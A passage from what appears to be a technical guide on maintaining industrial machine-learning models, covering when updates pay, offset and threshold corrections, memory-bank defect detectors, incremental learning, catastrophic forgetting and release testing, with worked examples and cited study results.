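Some models are not worth another update. Suppose a soft sensor saves 600 euros a day when it is fresh, and its K and c are the same as for the camera model. Even the best update schedule costs 800 euros a day, so maintaining the sensor loses money. The plant should use it until its benefit reaches zero, after 15 days, and then switch it off. Over those 15 days it saves 4,500 euros, less than the 8,000 euros an update costs. The camera model is worth updating because it cuts the daily cost of reviews and missed defects from 20,000 to 4,300 euros.

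The remaining life of the product matters too. If an ageing model costs 800 euros a day more than a fresh one would, an 8,000-euro update pays only if production continues for more than ten days. Regol and colleagues prove a more general limit. Over T periods, the best number of retrainings is at most

T − √(α/L)

where α is the cost of a retraining, in the units of the electricity table, and L is the most by which training on one more period's data can change the error rate. If the result is below 1, no retraining pays. With six months left, α = 0.36 and L = 0.01, the limit is zero.

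To decide whether an update is worth its cost, the business expert needs to know what the model currently earns. Oil & Gas Journal recommends comparing how the process behaves with the controller switched on and off. It reports that engineers and managers in most organisations choose what to maintain subjectively, without evidence of payback, and give the most attention to whatever causes the most trouble. A model that causes no trouble but brings no benefit could then stay in service for years.

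Žliobaitė and colleagues advise updating less often, or not at all, when the returns stay low. A model can still influence production after updates stop, so if the experts decide to stop updating it, they should also set a date or an error level at which operators will stop using it.

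## Correcting a model without retraining it

Some corrections cost much less than the camera line's 8,000-euro update because they don't change the trained model. Instead, people change an alarm threshold, a constant that the software adds to the model's output, or the stored examples that the model compares new cases with.

### Offset correction

The oldest method is to add an *offset* to a soft sensor's predictions and adjust it after each laboratory sample:

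new offset = (1 − α) × old offset + α × (laboratory value − prediction)

The prediction here is the model's own, before any offset, and α, which is between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the newest sample. For example, if α is 0.3, the model predicts 5.0 and the laboratory reports 5.4, the offset moves from 0 to 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. The operator then sees 5.12 when the model's own prediction is 5.0. If later samples are also 0.4 above the model's own prediction, the offset rises to 0.20, then 0.26, and reaches 88% of the difference after six samples in total.

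Operators also carry out steps that the formula doesn't show. Siang and colleagues describe a common arrangement in which the operator flips a switch when taking the sample, so that the software can later compare the laboratory value with the prediction from that moment. The result arrives hours or even days later and changes the offset only if the operator accepts it. If the operator flips the switch too early or too late, the software uses the wrong prediction. King adds in *Practical Process Control Part 22* that laboratory systems often record the scheduled sampling time instead of the actual one.

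A high α corrects a real change faster but adds more noise to the predictions. If the differences between laboratory results and model predictions are purely random, the offset increases the variance of the error by α/(2 − α), which is 18% for an α of 0.3. An α of 1 doubles the variance, as Quelhas and Pinto also found in *Soft sensor models*. They suggest a weight of one half if the average error and the variance matter equally to a plant.

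King considers the whole method flawed, because it treats every random laboratory error as partly real. He recommends keeping a running total of the differences between laboratory results and predictions. Suppose the differences for six samples are 0.1, −0.2, 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3. The running totals are 0.1, −0.1, 0, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.2. The total stays near zero for three samples and then climbs by about 0.4 per sample, which is the lasting error that the offset should correct. King's example uses the last six samples, though he thinks fewer would probably do. At three samples a day, collecting six takes two days. The refinery unit in *Data-based Design of Inferential Sensors for Petrochemical Industry* (2021) had 181 laboratory values from over two years of production, so collecting six there would take more than three weeks.

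That paper describes another common precaution, which is to change the offset only if the laboratory value differs significantly from the prediction. It also reports that operators trust a soft sensor more if it needs fewer corrections.

*Soft Sensor Model Maintenance*, a study by Chen, Castillo and colleagues with Dow Chemical, lists three possible causes of a large difference: a laboratory error, a real change in how the process behaves, and a process fault. Only a real change calls for a new model. Their system blocks updates while other statistics show that the process is abnormal, but it has no check for laboratory errors, which they call hard to identify. This makes the operator's accept-or-reject switch quite important.

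Software can catch the crudest mistakes. If someone types 9.4 instead of 5.4, the offset in the example becomes 1.32 instead of 0.12, and after six more correct samples it is still 0.14 too high. Rockwell Automation's *Lab Bias Tab*, a manual page for its soft-sensor software, lists settings for ignoring laboratory values that are too high, too low, too late or too different from the previous one. Engineers can also cap the offset. The default α is 0.5, and they can raise it for one or two samples after a product change.

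### What an offset cannot repair

An offset corrects an error that is the same size under all conditions. For example, if a model adds up its inputs and one thermometer always reads two degrees high, the prediction is always off by the same amount. An offset can't correct for a change in how strongly the inputs affect the result. Suppose the true value has become 1.1 times the prediction. When the model predicts 5.0, the true value is 5.5, and the offset settles at 0.5. If the plant then moves to conditions where the model predicts 2.0, the true value is 2.2 but the corrected prediction is 2.5. The error is now 0.3, compared with 0.2 without the offset. Multiplying by 1.1 would be right in both cases, and Rockwell Automation's software offers that option too, but an engineer has to know which kind of error it is.

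*Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (Zong, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to read shift and maintenance logs at the start of an operating period and predict what kind of error is likely, such as a sensor bias or a change in load. The software starts from this prediction, refines it as laboratory values and sensor readings arrive, and adds a limited correction to the output of the soft sensor, which is itself left unchanged.

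The correction was tested on scenarios from a tailings thickener in Nanjing that removes water from mining waste. For changes that barely show in the sensor readings, such as a failure in chemical dosing, it reduced one model's average error by 20.2%. Without the language model the reduction was 19.6%, so nearly all the benefit came from the laboratory values and sensor readings. Removing the limits on the correction had a much larger effect. The error on these hidden changes fell by 77%, but on changes that were visible in the readings, the corrected predictions were worse than the uncorrected ones.

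### Moving the alarm threshold

A plant can also change the score at which a camera model flags a part. In the earlier audit example, the 850 highest-scoring unflagged parts contained 15 of the 20 missed defects. Lowering the threshold to flag them would raise recall from 80% to 95%. It would cost 1,700 euros a day in reviews and save 3,000 euros in missed defects. But 835 of the 850 extra parts reviewed would be good, because a new threshold doesn't change how the model ranks the parts.

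Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, automate the choice of threshold for systems that detect unfamiliar cases. People label every flagged case and an audit sample of the rest. From these labels the software estimates what share of unfamiliar cases gets through, adds a margin for uncertainty, and picks a threshold that keeps the result below a set limit. (They call a case that gets through a false positive, because the system accepted it as familiar. On an inspection line it would be a missed defect.)

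Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak extended the method in *ASAT* (2025) so that feedback also changes the scoring. Their guarantee assumes that the labels are correct and that the mix of unfamiliar cases is stable. The second assumption fails in a factory where new kinds of defect keep appearing.

### A detector that stores examples of normal parts

*Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Roth, Pemula and colleagues, 2021) introduced PatchCore, a defect detector that needs only images of good parts. A neural network already trained on ordinary photographs turns each small area of an image (a *patch*) into a list of numbers. PatchCore stores a selection of these lists in a *memory bank*. It scores a new image by the distance between the image's most unusual patch and the patches in the bank. Its AUC was up to 0.996 on MVTec AD, a public set of 5,354 images in 15 categories such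 as screws, pills and leather.

PatchCore is still a standard baseline. *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (Ferrari, Osmani and Lamma, 2026) improved PatchCore's average AUC from 0.981 to 0.986 on three pharmaceutical inspection tasks. Its method fixes the memory bank before deployment, as is usual. If the glass supplier then changes the tint, good ampoules might keep causing false alarms until someone builds a new bank.

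Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari (2026), in *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction*, propose letting an inspector change the bank during production. Their detector calculates the score of an image x as

s(x) = the largest d₉(p) among the 784 patches p of the image

where d₉(p) is the average distance from p to the nine nearest patches in the bank. It flags the image if the score reaches a threshold τ. If the inspector looks at a flagged image and answers "normal", the software adds patches from that image to the bank, so similar images get lower scores from then on. A *novelty gate* limits which patches it adds. A patch p goes in only if

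distance from p to the nearest patch in the bank > τ_nov

They set τ_nov once, before any corrections, to the median of this distance for patches from normal images. The gate therefore leaves out patches that closely resemble ones already in the bank.

In a small example, each patch is a single number instead of 1,536, and its distance is averaged over the two nearest patches in the bank instead of nine. The bank contains 10, 11, 12, 20 and 21, the alarm threshold is 3 and τ_nov is 1. A new image has patches 11, 16 and 20. The patches 11 and 20 each have an average distance of 0.5, but 16 is 4 away from both 12 and 20, so the image scores 4 and the detector flags it. The inspector says it is normal. Only 16 passes the gate and enters the bank. A later image with a patch of 17 would have scored 3.5 before the correction but now scores 2, so the detector doesn't flag it. A scratch with a value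 of 30 still scores 9.5 and is flagged.

### Results on fifteen kinds of product

Abbas and colleagues tested the method on all 15 MVTec AD categories. For each category, they split the test images 20 different ways into a review pool (70%) and a held-out set (30%). They made corrections using only the review pool, one image at a time. They measured AUC on the held-out images because an image whose own patches are in the bank matches itself perfectly, which would inflate the score.

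In one experiment the detector started from only ten good images, as it might on a new line, and corrections continued for up to 90 reviews. AUC improved significantly in 12 of the 15 categories and fell significantly in none. In the 11 categories where ten images did clearly worse than the full training set, the corrections closed a median of 66% of the gap. The results varied widely:

| Category | AUC with ten images | After corrections | Full training set, no corrections | Average reviews |
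|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal nut | 0.677 | 0.927 | 0.900 | 42 |
| Zipper | 0.750 | 0.864 | 0.877 | 44 |
| Pill | 0.579 | 0.791 | 0.928 | 77 |
| Capsule | 0.560 | 0.699 | 0.940 | 80 |
| Screw | 0.467 | 0.671 | 0.870 | 90 |

A plant could perhaps use the corrected metal-nut detector, but hardly the ones for capsules and screws.

The starting point was also weaker than it had to be. Ten images contain 7,840 patches, and the experiment kept 1% of them, or 78, the same proportion as for the full training sets. The bank was later allowed to hold up to 12,000 patches, so all 7,840 would have fitted. A single correction can add up to 784 patches, ten times the initial bank. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the larger bank rather than the inspector's choice of images, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

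Corrections to a bank built from the full training set had mixed results. Without the gate, four categories improved significantly and four got significantly worse. The table shows some of the changes in AUC:

| Category | Before corrections | Change without gate | Change with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toothbrush | 0.826 | +0.146 | +0.101 |
| Metal nut | 0.900 | +0.098 | +0.089 |
| Pill | 0.928 | −0.023 | +0.007 |
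| Transistor | 0.962 | −0.024 | +0.005 |
| Grid | 0.866 | −0.047 | −0.031 |

Abbas and colleagues blame the losses on patches that duplicate what the bank already covers. Extra patches probably cause losses because they can only shorten distances, which lowers the scores of some defective images as well as good ones. The scores of good images fall more if the bank has gaps, but those of defective images may fall more if it doesn't. The gate prevented significant harm in every category except grid, and they could not explain that exception.

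Even in the categories that got worse, the results on the reviewed images improved, so an inspector who only watched the false alarms disappear would think the corrections were working. A plant that uses this method needs a set of labelled images that it never uses for corrections.

### Missed defects and the order of review

Abbas and colleagues also tried to correct missed defects by removing patches from the bank. When the inspector flagged a defective image that the detector had passed, the software found the image's most isolated patch and deleted the five stored patches nearest to it. In the toothbrush category, an average of 8.8 such corrections lowered the AUC from 0.826 to 0.814. On all 20 splits, correcting only false alarms gave exactly the same final AUC as correcting both false alarms and missed defects.

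One reason is that the deleted patches were often not the ones that had given the defect its low score. Deleting the patches that were responsible lowered the AUC from 0.811 to about 0.55 in a trial on a single split, because those patches also represented normal parts. Adding a second bank of confirmed defects also lowered the AUC, by 0.226 for pills and 0.299 for screws. The method therefore deals only with false alarms, and a plant that finds a missed defect has to lower the threshold or retrain the model.

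Choosing errors for review by uncertainty sampling rather than at random made no significant difference to the final result in any category. But in most categories the reviews continued until no errors were left, so reviewers corrected largely the same images with either method. With metal nuts, uncertainty sampling reached the best result after four reviews and random picking after nine, so the choice of method might well matter to a plant with time for only five.

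### What the simulated inspector knew

These experiments used a simulated inspector. The software took each verdict from the benchmark's true labels, so every verdict was correct. It also used those labels to select for review only the images that the detector had got wrong. A factory would first have to find its missed defects with an audit.

In the toothbrush category, Abbas and colleagues report that 12.6 reviews gave nearly the same AUC as labelling all 29 or so images in the pool and adding every normal one, with 43% of the labelling. Most of the other 16 images were defects that the detector had correctly flagged. A real inspector would have had to check those too, to find out whether the alarms were correct, so the real saving would be smaller.

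The software also used the true labels to set the alarm threshold. After every correction, it moved the threshold to the 90th percentile of the scores of normal images in the pool, so about a tenth of those images always scored above it. The pool had about eight normal toothbrush images, and the corrections used 7.6 of them on average. The toothbrush result therefore mostly shows that a sparse bank improves when people add almost every normal image they have. On the camera line, a 90th-percentile threshold would flag about 990 good parts a day instead of 70.

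The method could still work in a factory. Inspectors on the camera line already check all 150 flagged parts, so they identify 70 false alarms a day without extra checks. Missed defects don't matter for this purpose, because the corrections for them didn't work. It remains unclear what happens when the inspector is wrong.

### Wrong corrections and how to undo them

Abbas and colleagues warn that mistakes would do the most damage to a small bank. If an inspector labels one defective image as normal, that can add 784 patches, which is less than 7% of a 12,000-patch bank but ten times the size of a 78-patch bank.

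The gate offers no protection, because patches that show a defect are usually the least like anything in the bank. Suppose the patch of 16 in the small example was really a dent. Another dent, with a value of 15, would have scored 3.5 before the correction, but now it scores 2 and the detector passes it.

If the camera line's reviewers are wrong 10% of the time and every "normal" verdict changes the bank, 8 of the day's 71 corrections would make the detector more likely to accept a defect. Requiring two people to reach the same verdict independently would cut the 8 to about one. Inspectors should also be able to pass on a doubtful image without changing the model. Abbas and colleagues want this option evaluated in a live trial.

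Some mistakes will still get through, so the plant needs a log and an undo function. For an offset, the log should contain the laboratory value, the sampling time, the offset before and after, and the person who accepted the result. If the laboratory later withdraws a value, the software can recalculate the offset from the remaining values. For a memory bank, the log should contain the image, the verdict, the inspector, the patches added, and the alarm threshold before and after.

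Deleting patches that were added to a memory bank by mistake doesn't fully undo the correction. While they were in the bank, the gate may have kept out good patches that resembled them. If the bank had reached its size limit, the software will also have deleted other patches at random to make room. Regularly saving a copy of the bank is safer. When someone discovers a wrong verdict, the data expert can restore the last copy saved before the mistake and repeat all the later corrections except the wrong one.

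## Retraining and incremental learning

Restoring a memory bank does not change the neural network behind it. If production has changed too much for offsets, thresholds or stored examples to compensate, the data expert has to change the model's own parameters. They can either retrain the model from scratch or use *incremental learning*, which updates the existing model with new data.

Engineers have long updated soft sensors this way, because labels keep arriving from the laboratory. *Review of adaptation mechanisms for data-driven soft sensors* (Kadlec, Grbić and Gabrys, 2011) divides the methods into moving windows, recursive adaptation and ensembles. Another approach, just-in-time modelling, builds a new model for each prediction.

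### Moving windows

A moving window contains the latest n labelled cases, and the software refits the model on those alone. With 50 cases and one laboratory sample every four hours, the window covers 200 hours, or just over eight days.

The window length is a compromise between adapting quickly and having enough samples to fit the model. Ten samples after a change of supplier, a 50-sample window still contains 40 samples from the old supplier, so the model mostly describes the old material. A 15-sample window would adapt sooner, but 15 samples can't determine many coefficients. The penicillin model mentioned at the start has 22 inputs, and a linear model with that many inputs and a constant needs at least 23 samples, or far more if the laboratory values are noisy.

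*An Exploratory Analysis of Biased Learners in Soft-Sensing Frames* (2019) found a fixed-length window ineffective against the "harsh" drifts in data from a debutanizer, a refinery column that removes butane, and used a variable-length window instead. Any window also depends on people continuing to take samples. *Small Moving Window Calibration Models for Soft Sensing Processes with Limited History* (2017) states that the method requires new laboratory reference values throughout the process.

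### Recursive updates

A recursive method adjusts the existing coefficients after each sample and then no longer needs the sample. The standard version for a linear model is recursive least squares. Let x be the inputs, y the laboratory value and θ the model's coefficients. P is a matrix that measures how uncertain the coefficients are. For each new sample, the software calculates

error = y − xᵀθ

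K = Px / (λ + xᵀPx)

new θ = θ + K × error

new P = (P − KxᵀP) / λ

K determines how far each coefficient moves. The *forgetting factor* λ, a number just below 1, makes old samples count less. The newest sample has a weight of 1, the one before it λ, the one before that λ², and so on. These weights add up to 1/(1 − λ), which is the method's effective memory. With λ = 0.98, that is about 50 samples, or 200 hours at one laboratory sample every four hours. If the laboratory switches to sampling every eight hours, the same λ gives a memory of 400 hours, so someone has to tell the data expert about the new schedule.

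The trade-off between following change and following noise is easiest to calculate for a model that consists of a single constant. K then settles at 1 − λ, and the method becomes the offset correction from the previous section with α = 1 − λ. The table assumes a sample every four hours and gives the random error of the estimate as a percentage of the random error in one laboratory value.

| λ | Effective memory | Random error | Time to absorb 90% of a sudden change |
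|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 samples (40 hours) | 23% | 22 samples (under 4 days) |
| 0.98 | 50 samples (200 hours) | 10% | 114 samples (19 days) |
| 0.995 | 200 samples (800 hours) | 5% | 460 samples (77 days) |

The best forgetting factor λ depends on how fast the process drifts. Suppose the true value rises by a thousandth of the laboratory's random error with each sample. The typical error from noise and delay combined is then 23% of that random error for λ = 0.90, 11% for 0.98 and 21% for 0.995. If the drift is ten times as fast, the error rises to 50% for 0.98 but only to 25% for 0.90.

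Recursive least squares can also become unreliable when an input stays constant for weeks, perhaps because a controller holds it there. The new samples contain no information about the input's effect, but the method keeps discounting the old samples that did. With λ = 0.98, the corresponding part of P grows about 7.5-fold over 100 such samples. When the input moves again, a single noisy laboratory value can make its coefficient badly wrong. Engineers therefore often pause the updates or limit P when the data vary little.

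Many plants use recursive partial least squares, which condenses correlated sensor readings into a few combined variables and updates the model with every new laboratory value. It needs no archive of old data, which helps if the plant has deleted its records. But such frequent updates make the model hard to approve, because nobody can test each version before it goes live.

### Ensembles and just-in-time models

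An *ensemble* combines the predictions of several models and changes their weights over time. If one model predicts 5.0 with a weight of 75% and another predicts 6.0 with a weight of 25%, the combined prediction is 5.25. If the next laboratory values are all close to 6, the software might swap the weights, which would raise the combined prediction to 5.75. The first model stays in the ensemble and can regain its weight if the old conditions return.

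*Machine Learning Methods for Small Data and Upstream Bioprocessing Applications* (2025) describes an ensemble of three models that estimates the amount of yeast in a fermentation tank. If a sensor becomes noisy or drifts, the ensemble gives less weight to the model that has become unreliable.

A *just-in-time model* is built for a single prediction and discarded afterward. When new readings arrive, the software searches the archive for similar past cases and fits a small model to them. *Semi-supervised Approach to Soft Sensor Modeling for Fault Detection in Industrial Systems* (2019) mentions a variant that uses all past cases but weights them by similarity. Just-in-time modeling suits a plant that switches between products. If the plant returns to a grade it last made six months ago, the latest 50 samples contain no examples of that grade, while the archive might contain hundreds.

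However, the search compares only inputs. If a catalyst has aged in those six months, the same temperatures and flows now give a different product, so the outputs recorded for the most similar old cases are out of date. A just-in-time model therefore works well for input drift that returns to familiar conditions, but not for concept drift unless the search also favours recent cases.

### Choosing the update method batch by batch

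Most adaptive soft sensors apply the same update every time. Bakirov, Gabrys and Fay (2016), in *Multiple Adaptive Mechanisms for Data-driven Soft Sensors*, tested whether choosing the method separately for each batch of data works better. They used an ensemble of recursive models with five options: change nothing, add the new data, add the new data and discount the old, recalculate the ensemble's weights, or add a new model.

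In the flexible strategy, the software tries each option on part of the latest batch and tests it on the rest, repeats this ten times, then applies the option with the lowest average error. A second step, retrospective correction, begins when the labels for the next batch arrive. The software works out which option would have been best one batch earlier, returns the model to the state that option would have produced, and continues from there.

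They ran the strategies on recorded data from three industrial processes. The targets were catalyst activity (which came from a simulation), nitrogen oxides in the exhaust of a thermal oxidizer, and moisture in a dried product. The table gives the mean absolute error for the smallest batches they tested, which had 30 to 50 samples.

| | Catalyst | Oxidizer | Drier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates after the first batch | 0.310 | 0.675 | 0.00077 |
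| New model from the latest batch only | 0.024 | 0.459 | 0.00006 |
| Discount old data and add a model, every time | 0.035 | 0.441 | 0.00004 |
| Best of the fixed strategies | 0.023 | 0.441 | 0.00001 |
| Flexible choice with correction | 0.018 | 0.415 | 0.00001 |
| Best choice with knowledge of the next batch | 0.015 | 0.373 | 0.000003 |

For the catalyst model, most of the improvement came simply from updating the model. The drier model hardly needed updates, since its error was already below 0.001 on a quantity that Bakirov and colleagues plot from −10 to 10.

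They conclude that flexible choice with correction is generally the most accurate, which slightly overstates the results. In eight of the nine combinations of process and batch size, it beat the usual practice of applying everything every time, but it beat the best fixed strategy in only five. Still, a plant doesn't know in advance which fixed strategy will be best, so a method that comes close without that knowledge is useful.

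Adapting to noise can also make a model's predictions worse. The oxidizer's readings reached extreme values roughly every five batches, and the strategy that applied everything often made larger errors just afterwards. Bakirov and colleagues attribute this to the model fitting the extremes too closely. Automatic selection was also unreliable. With the smallest oxidizer batches, it matched the best choice in hindsight only 41% of the time.

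### Catastrophic forgetting

A model trained on a short window of recent data loses older information by design, and an engineer can calculate how fast. Neural networks can also lose earlier abilities abruptly when people train them on new data, which is called *catastrophic forgetting*. A network uses the same weights for many purposes, so changing them for a new product also changes its output for older products.

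Training a model only on new data can make it worse on old data, as in a toy network with two weights, a and b. The network predicts a for product A and a + b for product B, and the right answers are 2 and 3. Training on product A gives a = 2 and leaves b at 0. If the data expert then trains on product B alone, each step raises both weights equally, and training stops at a = 2.5 and b = 0.5. The prediction for B is now correct, but the prediction for A has moved from 2 to 2.5. The weights a = 2 and b = 1 would have been right for both products, but any weights that add up to 3 fit the data for B equally well.

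In a factory, this error can stay hidden as long as the line makes only product B. A test on recent production would give perfect results. The damage appears when a customer reorders product A, perhaps a year later, and the inspection model passes defects it used to catch.

There are several remedies, and all of them work in the toy network:

- **Replay** mixes some old cases into the new training data. Cases of product A pull a back to 2, so b has to rise to 1.
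- **Regularisation** adds a penalty for changing weights that matter for the old product. A penalty on moving a away from 2 has the same result.
- **Small added modules** leave the old weights frozen and train only new ones. If a can't change, training moves b to 1.

Real networks have millions of weights, few of which are used for only one product, so each remedy works only partly. Regularisation doesn't require the plant to keep old images, but the software has to estimate which weights matter. Replay requires storage, and somebody has to decide what to store.

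In *Replay-Driven Continual Learning for the Industrial Internet of Things*, Sen, Nielsen and colleagues tested different amounts of replay on recorded data from machining and broaching, with tasks such as predicting tool wear. Without replay, the networks forgot what they had learned. Networks that replayed only part of the old data did better than those that replayed all of it. One plausible reason is that some of the old data no longer described the process.

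### Experiments with a series of products

The benchmark *InCLAD* (Marcjan, Wilk-Kołodziejczyk and Corizzo, 2026) tests how well defect detectors perform as a plant keeps adding products. It arranges five public image collections into 17 sequences of 3 to 27 components. A detector trains on one component at a time, using only images without defective parts. After each step, the benchmark tests it on every component so far.

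They compared two versions of each of nine detection methods. The naive version simply trained on each new component. In the continual version, six methods replayed old images, and the other three kept separate memory banks or statistics for each component. The table shows averages over all nine methods and the 15 sequences that each use a single collection. "Forgetting" is the average effect of later training on the AUC for earlier components.

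| | Naive | Continual |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, is the image defective? | 0.588 | 0.737 |
| Forgetting | −0.088 | −0.027 |
| AUC, where is the defect? | 0.718 | 0.860 |
| Forgetting | −0.074 | −0.010 |

The naive detectors did little better than guessing at recognising defective images. When the detectors learned the three-product collection from easy to hard, later training lowered the naive versions' AUC on earlier products by 0.289, compared with 0.046 for the continual versions.

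An average AUC of 0.737 is still far too low for an inspection line, and even the three best methods reached only about 0.79 on the sequences of 27 components. PatchCore reached up to 0.996 on one of the same collections when each category had its own memory bank. For a plant with a few dozen products, it may be simpler to keep a separate model for each and load the right one at changeover.

This requires knowing which product is on the line. The detectors with separate banks did not have this information, so they scored each image against every bank and used the lowest score. That could hide a defect, for instance if a housing with a missing hole matches the bank for a variant that never has the hole. A factory usually knows from its production schedule which variant it is making, so the software wouldn't need to infer it from the image.

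The order in which the continual versions learned components also affected their average AUC, which was 0.764 when they started with easy components and 0.708 when they started with hard ones. Plants can rarely choose the order in which customers want products, though they may be able to choose which products get the system first. Marcjan and colleagues note that the benchmark doesn't cover changes in quality standards or cameras.

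### Training a small module

Some factories have too many variants to have a separate model for each. In remanufacturing, for example, workers restore used parts whose type and condition vary from one delivery to the next. *Multi-Level Feature Fusion for Continual Learning in Visual Quality Inspection* (Bauer, Geng and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this situation that combines a small module with replay.

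Bauer and colleagues took networks already trained on large general image collections and froze them. A small module receives information from four depths of the frozen network and decides whether the part is good or defective. Using only the last layer worked much worse. They suggest that the last layer mostly represents whole objects, whereas inspection depends on edges and rough surfaces, which earlier layers represent better.

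For three of the four networks, the module had 2 to 10% as many trainable weights as the full network. The fourth network was so small that the module was nearly as large. Freezing also helps with replay, because software that selects old images by comparing their internal representations doesn't have to recalculate those representations after every update.

The main experiment used images of used gearbox parts, divided into five groups by part type. Each network was trained on 1,500 images of the first group, then updated four times, once for each new group, with 25, 250 or 1,000 old images mixed in. With few old images, the module led to less forgetting than full training. With 1,000, full training was better for three of the four networks, by up to one percentage point. For a plant that stores plenty of old images, the module therefore saves computing time but doesn't improve accuracy.

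The models were also tested on part types that had not yet appeared in training. The table shows the F1 scores with 25 old images.

| Network | Full training | Small module |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 0.656 | 0.770 |
| ResNet50 | 0.734 | 0.764 |
| DINO | 0.706 | 0.777 |
| Swin | 0.761 | 0.754 |

The module helped in three of four cases, but no model scored above 0.78. Inspectors would still have to check new part types themselves until they have labelled enough images.

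### Fine-tuning before the labels arrive

In these inspection experiments, the labels for a new product were available before the update. A soft sensor, however, may have to predict for hours before laboratory results arrive. In *Drift-Aware Online Dynamic Learning for Nonstationary Multivariate Time Series*, Zhao, Yang and Wang (2026) tried to update a model during that gap. The model predicts five laboratory values for sinter, the lumps that a steelworks makes from fine iron ore.

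The software compares the latest five production cycles with the five to which it last adapted the model, using maximum mean discrepancy, which needs no labels. The size of the difference determines how much of the network it retrains:

| Drift score | Response |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | No drift-triggered update |
| 0.05 to 0.12 | Retrain the output layer only |
| 0.12 to 0.20 | Also retrain the upper layers |
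| 0.20 or more | Retrain the whole network |

After a mild change, the software leaves most of the network untouched, which limits forgetting. It waits at least three cycles between updates and treats the first three drift alarms as mild, whatever their score.

Retraining requires labelled data, unlike drift detection. Each update uses at least 300 labelled cases, and the current five cycles can supply at most five of them. The software fills the gap with artificially altered copies and with old cases, choosing those most similar to current conditions from a store of up to 800. The method can therefore prepare a model for conditions that resemble something in the store. If a new ore were unlike any before it, the store would contain nothing suitable, and the plant would have to wait for laboratory results.

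Zhao and colleagues tested this on 2,283 two-hour cycles from a Chinese steelworks, covering about seven months. They trained the model on the first 1,500 cycles and ran it on the rest in order. It was more accurate than five other models. In another comparison, a version that updated only in response to drift did almost as well as the full method, whereas removing the drift response made the errors clearly larger.

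The percentage errors are very low, but any sensible guess would be close because the quantities hardly vary. R² takes this into account. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the test-period average.

| Laboratory value | Average error | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Total iron | 0.32% | −0.26 |
| Iron(II) oxide | 2.68% | 0.08 |
| Silica | 1.03% | 0.66 |
| Calcium oxide | 1.09% | 0.47 |
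| Basicity | 0.78% | 0.21 |

For total iron, the updated model did worse than a constant prediction equal to the period's average. This comparison is somewhat harsh, because nobody knows that average in advance. Updating helped a great deal, since the best of the other models had an average R² of −1.54, but only the silica and perhaps the calcium oxide predictions look useful to an operator.

### What people contribute to an update

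The experiments by Bakirov, Sen, Marcjan, Bauer, Zhao and their colleagues all used recorded data that already included the labels, so no operator had to supply any during a shift. In a working plant, people have to provide several things that the researchers took for granted.

Incremental learning needs a steady supply of labels. If the laboratory stops sampling for a week, a recursive model stops adapting for that week, whatever its forgetting factor.

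People can also record what has changed. If a shift leader writes "new supplier from Monday" in the log, the data expert can temporarily lower λ from 0.98 to 0.90. In the single-constant example, the model then absorbs 90% of the change after 37 samples, about six days, instead of 19 days. Without the note, the data expert might keep λ low all the time and accept more noise, or keep it high and adapt late. The software by Zong and colleagues can read such entries, but an operator still has to write them.

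Somebody must also decide which old data to keep. In the system that Sen and colleagues describe, an engineer sets the share of old data to replay and the rules for deleting the rest. The engineer needs advice from a business expert, who knows which products customers may reorder. If the sintering store held only the latest 800 two-hour cycles, it would cover just 67 days and by July would contain nothing from the winter. A plant could instead reserve space for each season or product. The choice of individual images seems to matter less. In the gearbox experiment, elaborate selection methods did only slightly better than picking images at random in equal numbers from each class.

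Before old images are replayed in retraining, an inspector has to check their labels and relabel any that follow an outdated standard. If Osram had replayed weld pictures labelled under its earlier standard, the network would have learned that standard again.

### Demonstrating corrections to a robot

For a robot, a correction can be a movement instead of a label. Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, describe a two-armed robot at a factory of the Korean robot maker Neuromeka, where they all work. The robot picks up an electric motor, pushes three flexible cables into holes in its circuit board and solders them. The gap between cable and hole is only 0.3 to 0.6 mm.

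People first guided a robot through the task by remote control, and a neural network learned to imitate the movements. Engineers then let the network run until it failed, demonstrated the right movement from that point, and added these corrections to the training data. This technique, called DAgger, produces examples of the situations that the network's mistakes lead to, which are rare in smooth demonstrations.

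| Task | First demonstrations | Corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Cable insertion | 180 (19 min 18 s) | 5 (16 s) |
| Soldering | 36 (3 min 19 s) | 14 (38 s) |

The corrections came before launch, and Kim and colleagues count them as part of the training data for the robot's production run. The corrections are therefore not an example of operators teaching a deployed model.

The run took place on a live production line with workers nearby. In 5 hours and 10 minutes of operation, the robot made 108 motors and succeeded in 322 of 324 insertion-and-soldering operations. Workers loaded parts, removed finished motors and tested them. They found both failures during routine inspection and repaired each in about 47 seconds. They also caused two of the three stoppages by forgetting to load cables.

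In both failures, a cable caught on the edge of its hole, then snapped in and vibrated. For a moment it looked fully inserted, and the software ended the task too early. To prevent this, the engineers added a rule after the run that the success signal must last for half a second, along with checks for seven other kinds of fault. The rule required no new demonstrations or retraining.

In later tests with deliberate faults, the half-second rule dealt with every premature ending. The check for failed soldering caught only 78% of cases, so operators still need to inspect the finished motors when they unload them every 12 to 15 minutes.

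## Testing and releasing an updated model

Neuromeka's engineers could deliberately repeat a soldering fault to see whether their software caught it. A retrained model is harder to check, because its mistakes may be rare and scattered over thousands of parts. A plant therefore needs *release tests*, which an updated model must pass before it replaces the current one.

Testing is safest away from the live system. In *Adapting to Changes*, Antony, Jalušić and colleagues (2024) describe a design in which a "hot" loop analyses live data and acts on them, while software retrains the model on a separate "cold" path. A bad update on the cold path does no harm unless it reaches the hot loop. The researchers validated the design on the gluing process at a parquet manufacturer.

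Published designs for factories seldom name who approves each step in between. A sensible division would give each decision to the people who can judge the result:

| Step | What it can reveal | Who signs off |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on recent and older cases | Poor adaptation, forgotten products | Data expert |
| Comparison with the current model | Whether the gain justifies a change | Business expert |
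| Parallel running | Faults in cameras, timing or data transfer | Data expert |
| Limited release | Trouble for the people and machines that use the outputs | Operators and business expert |
| Full release | Rare faults | Business expert |
| Rollback or fallback | – | Any operator, without asking first |

### Tests on recent and older production

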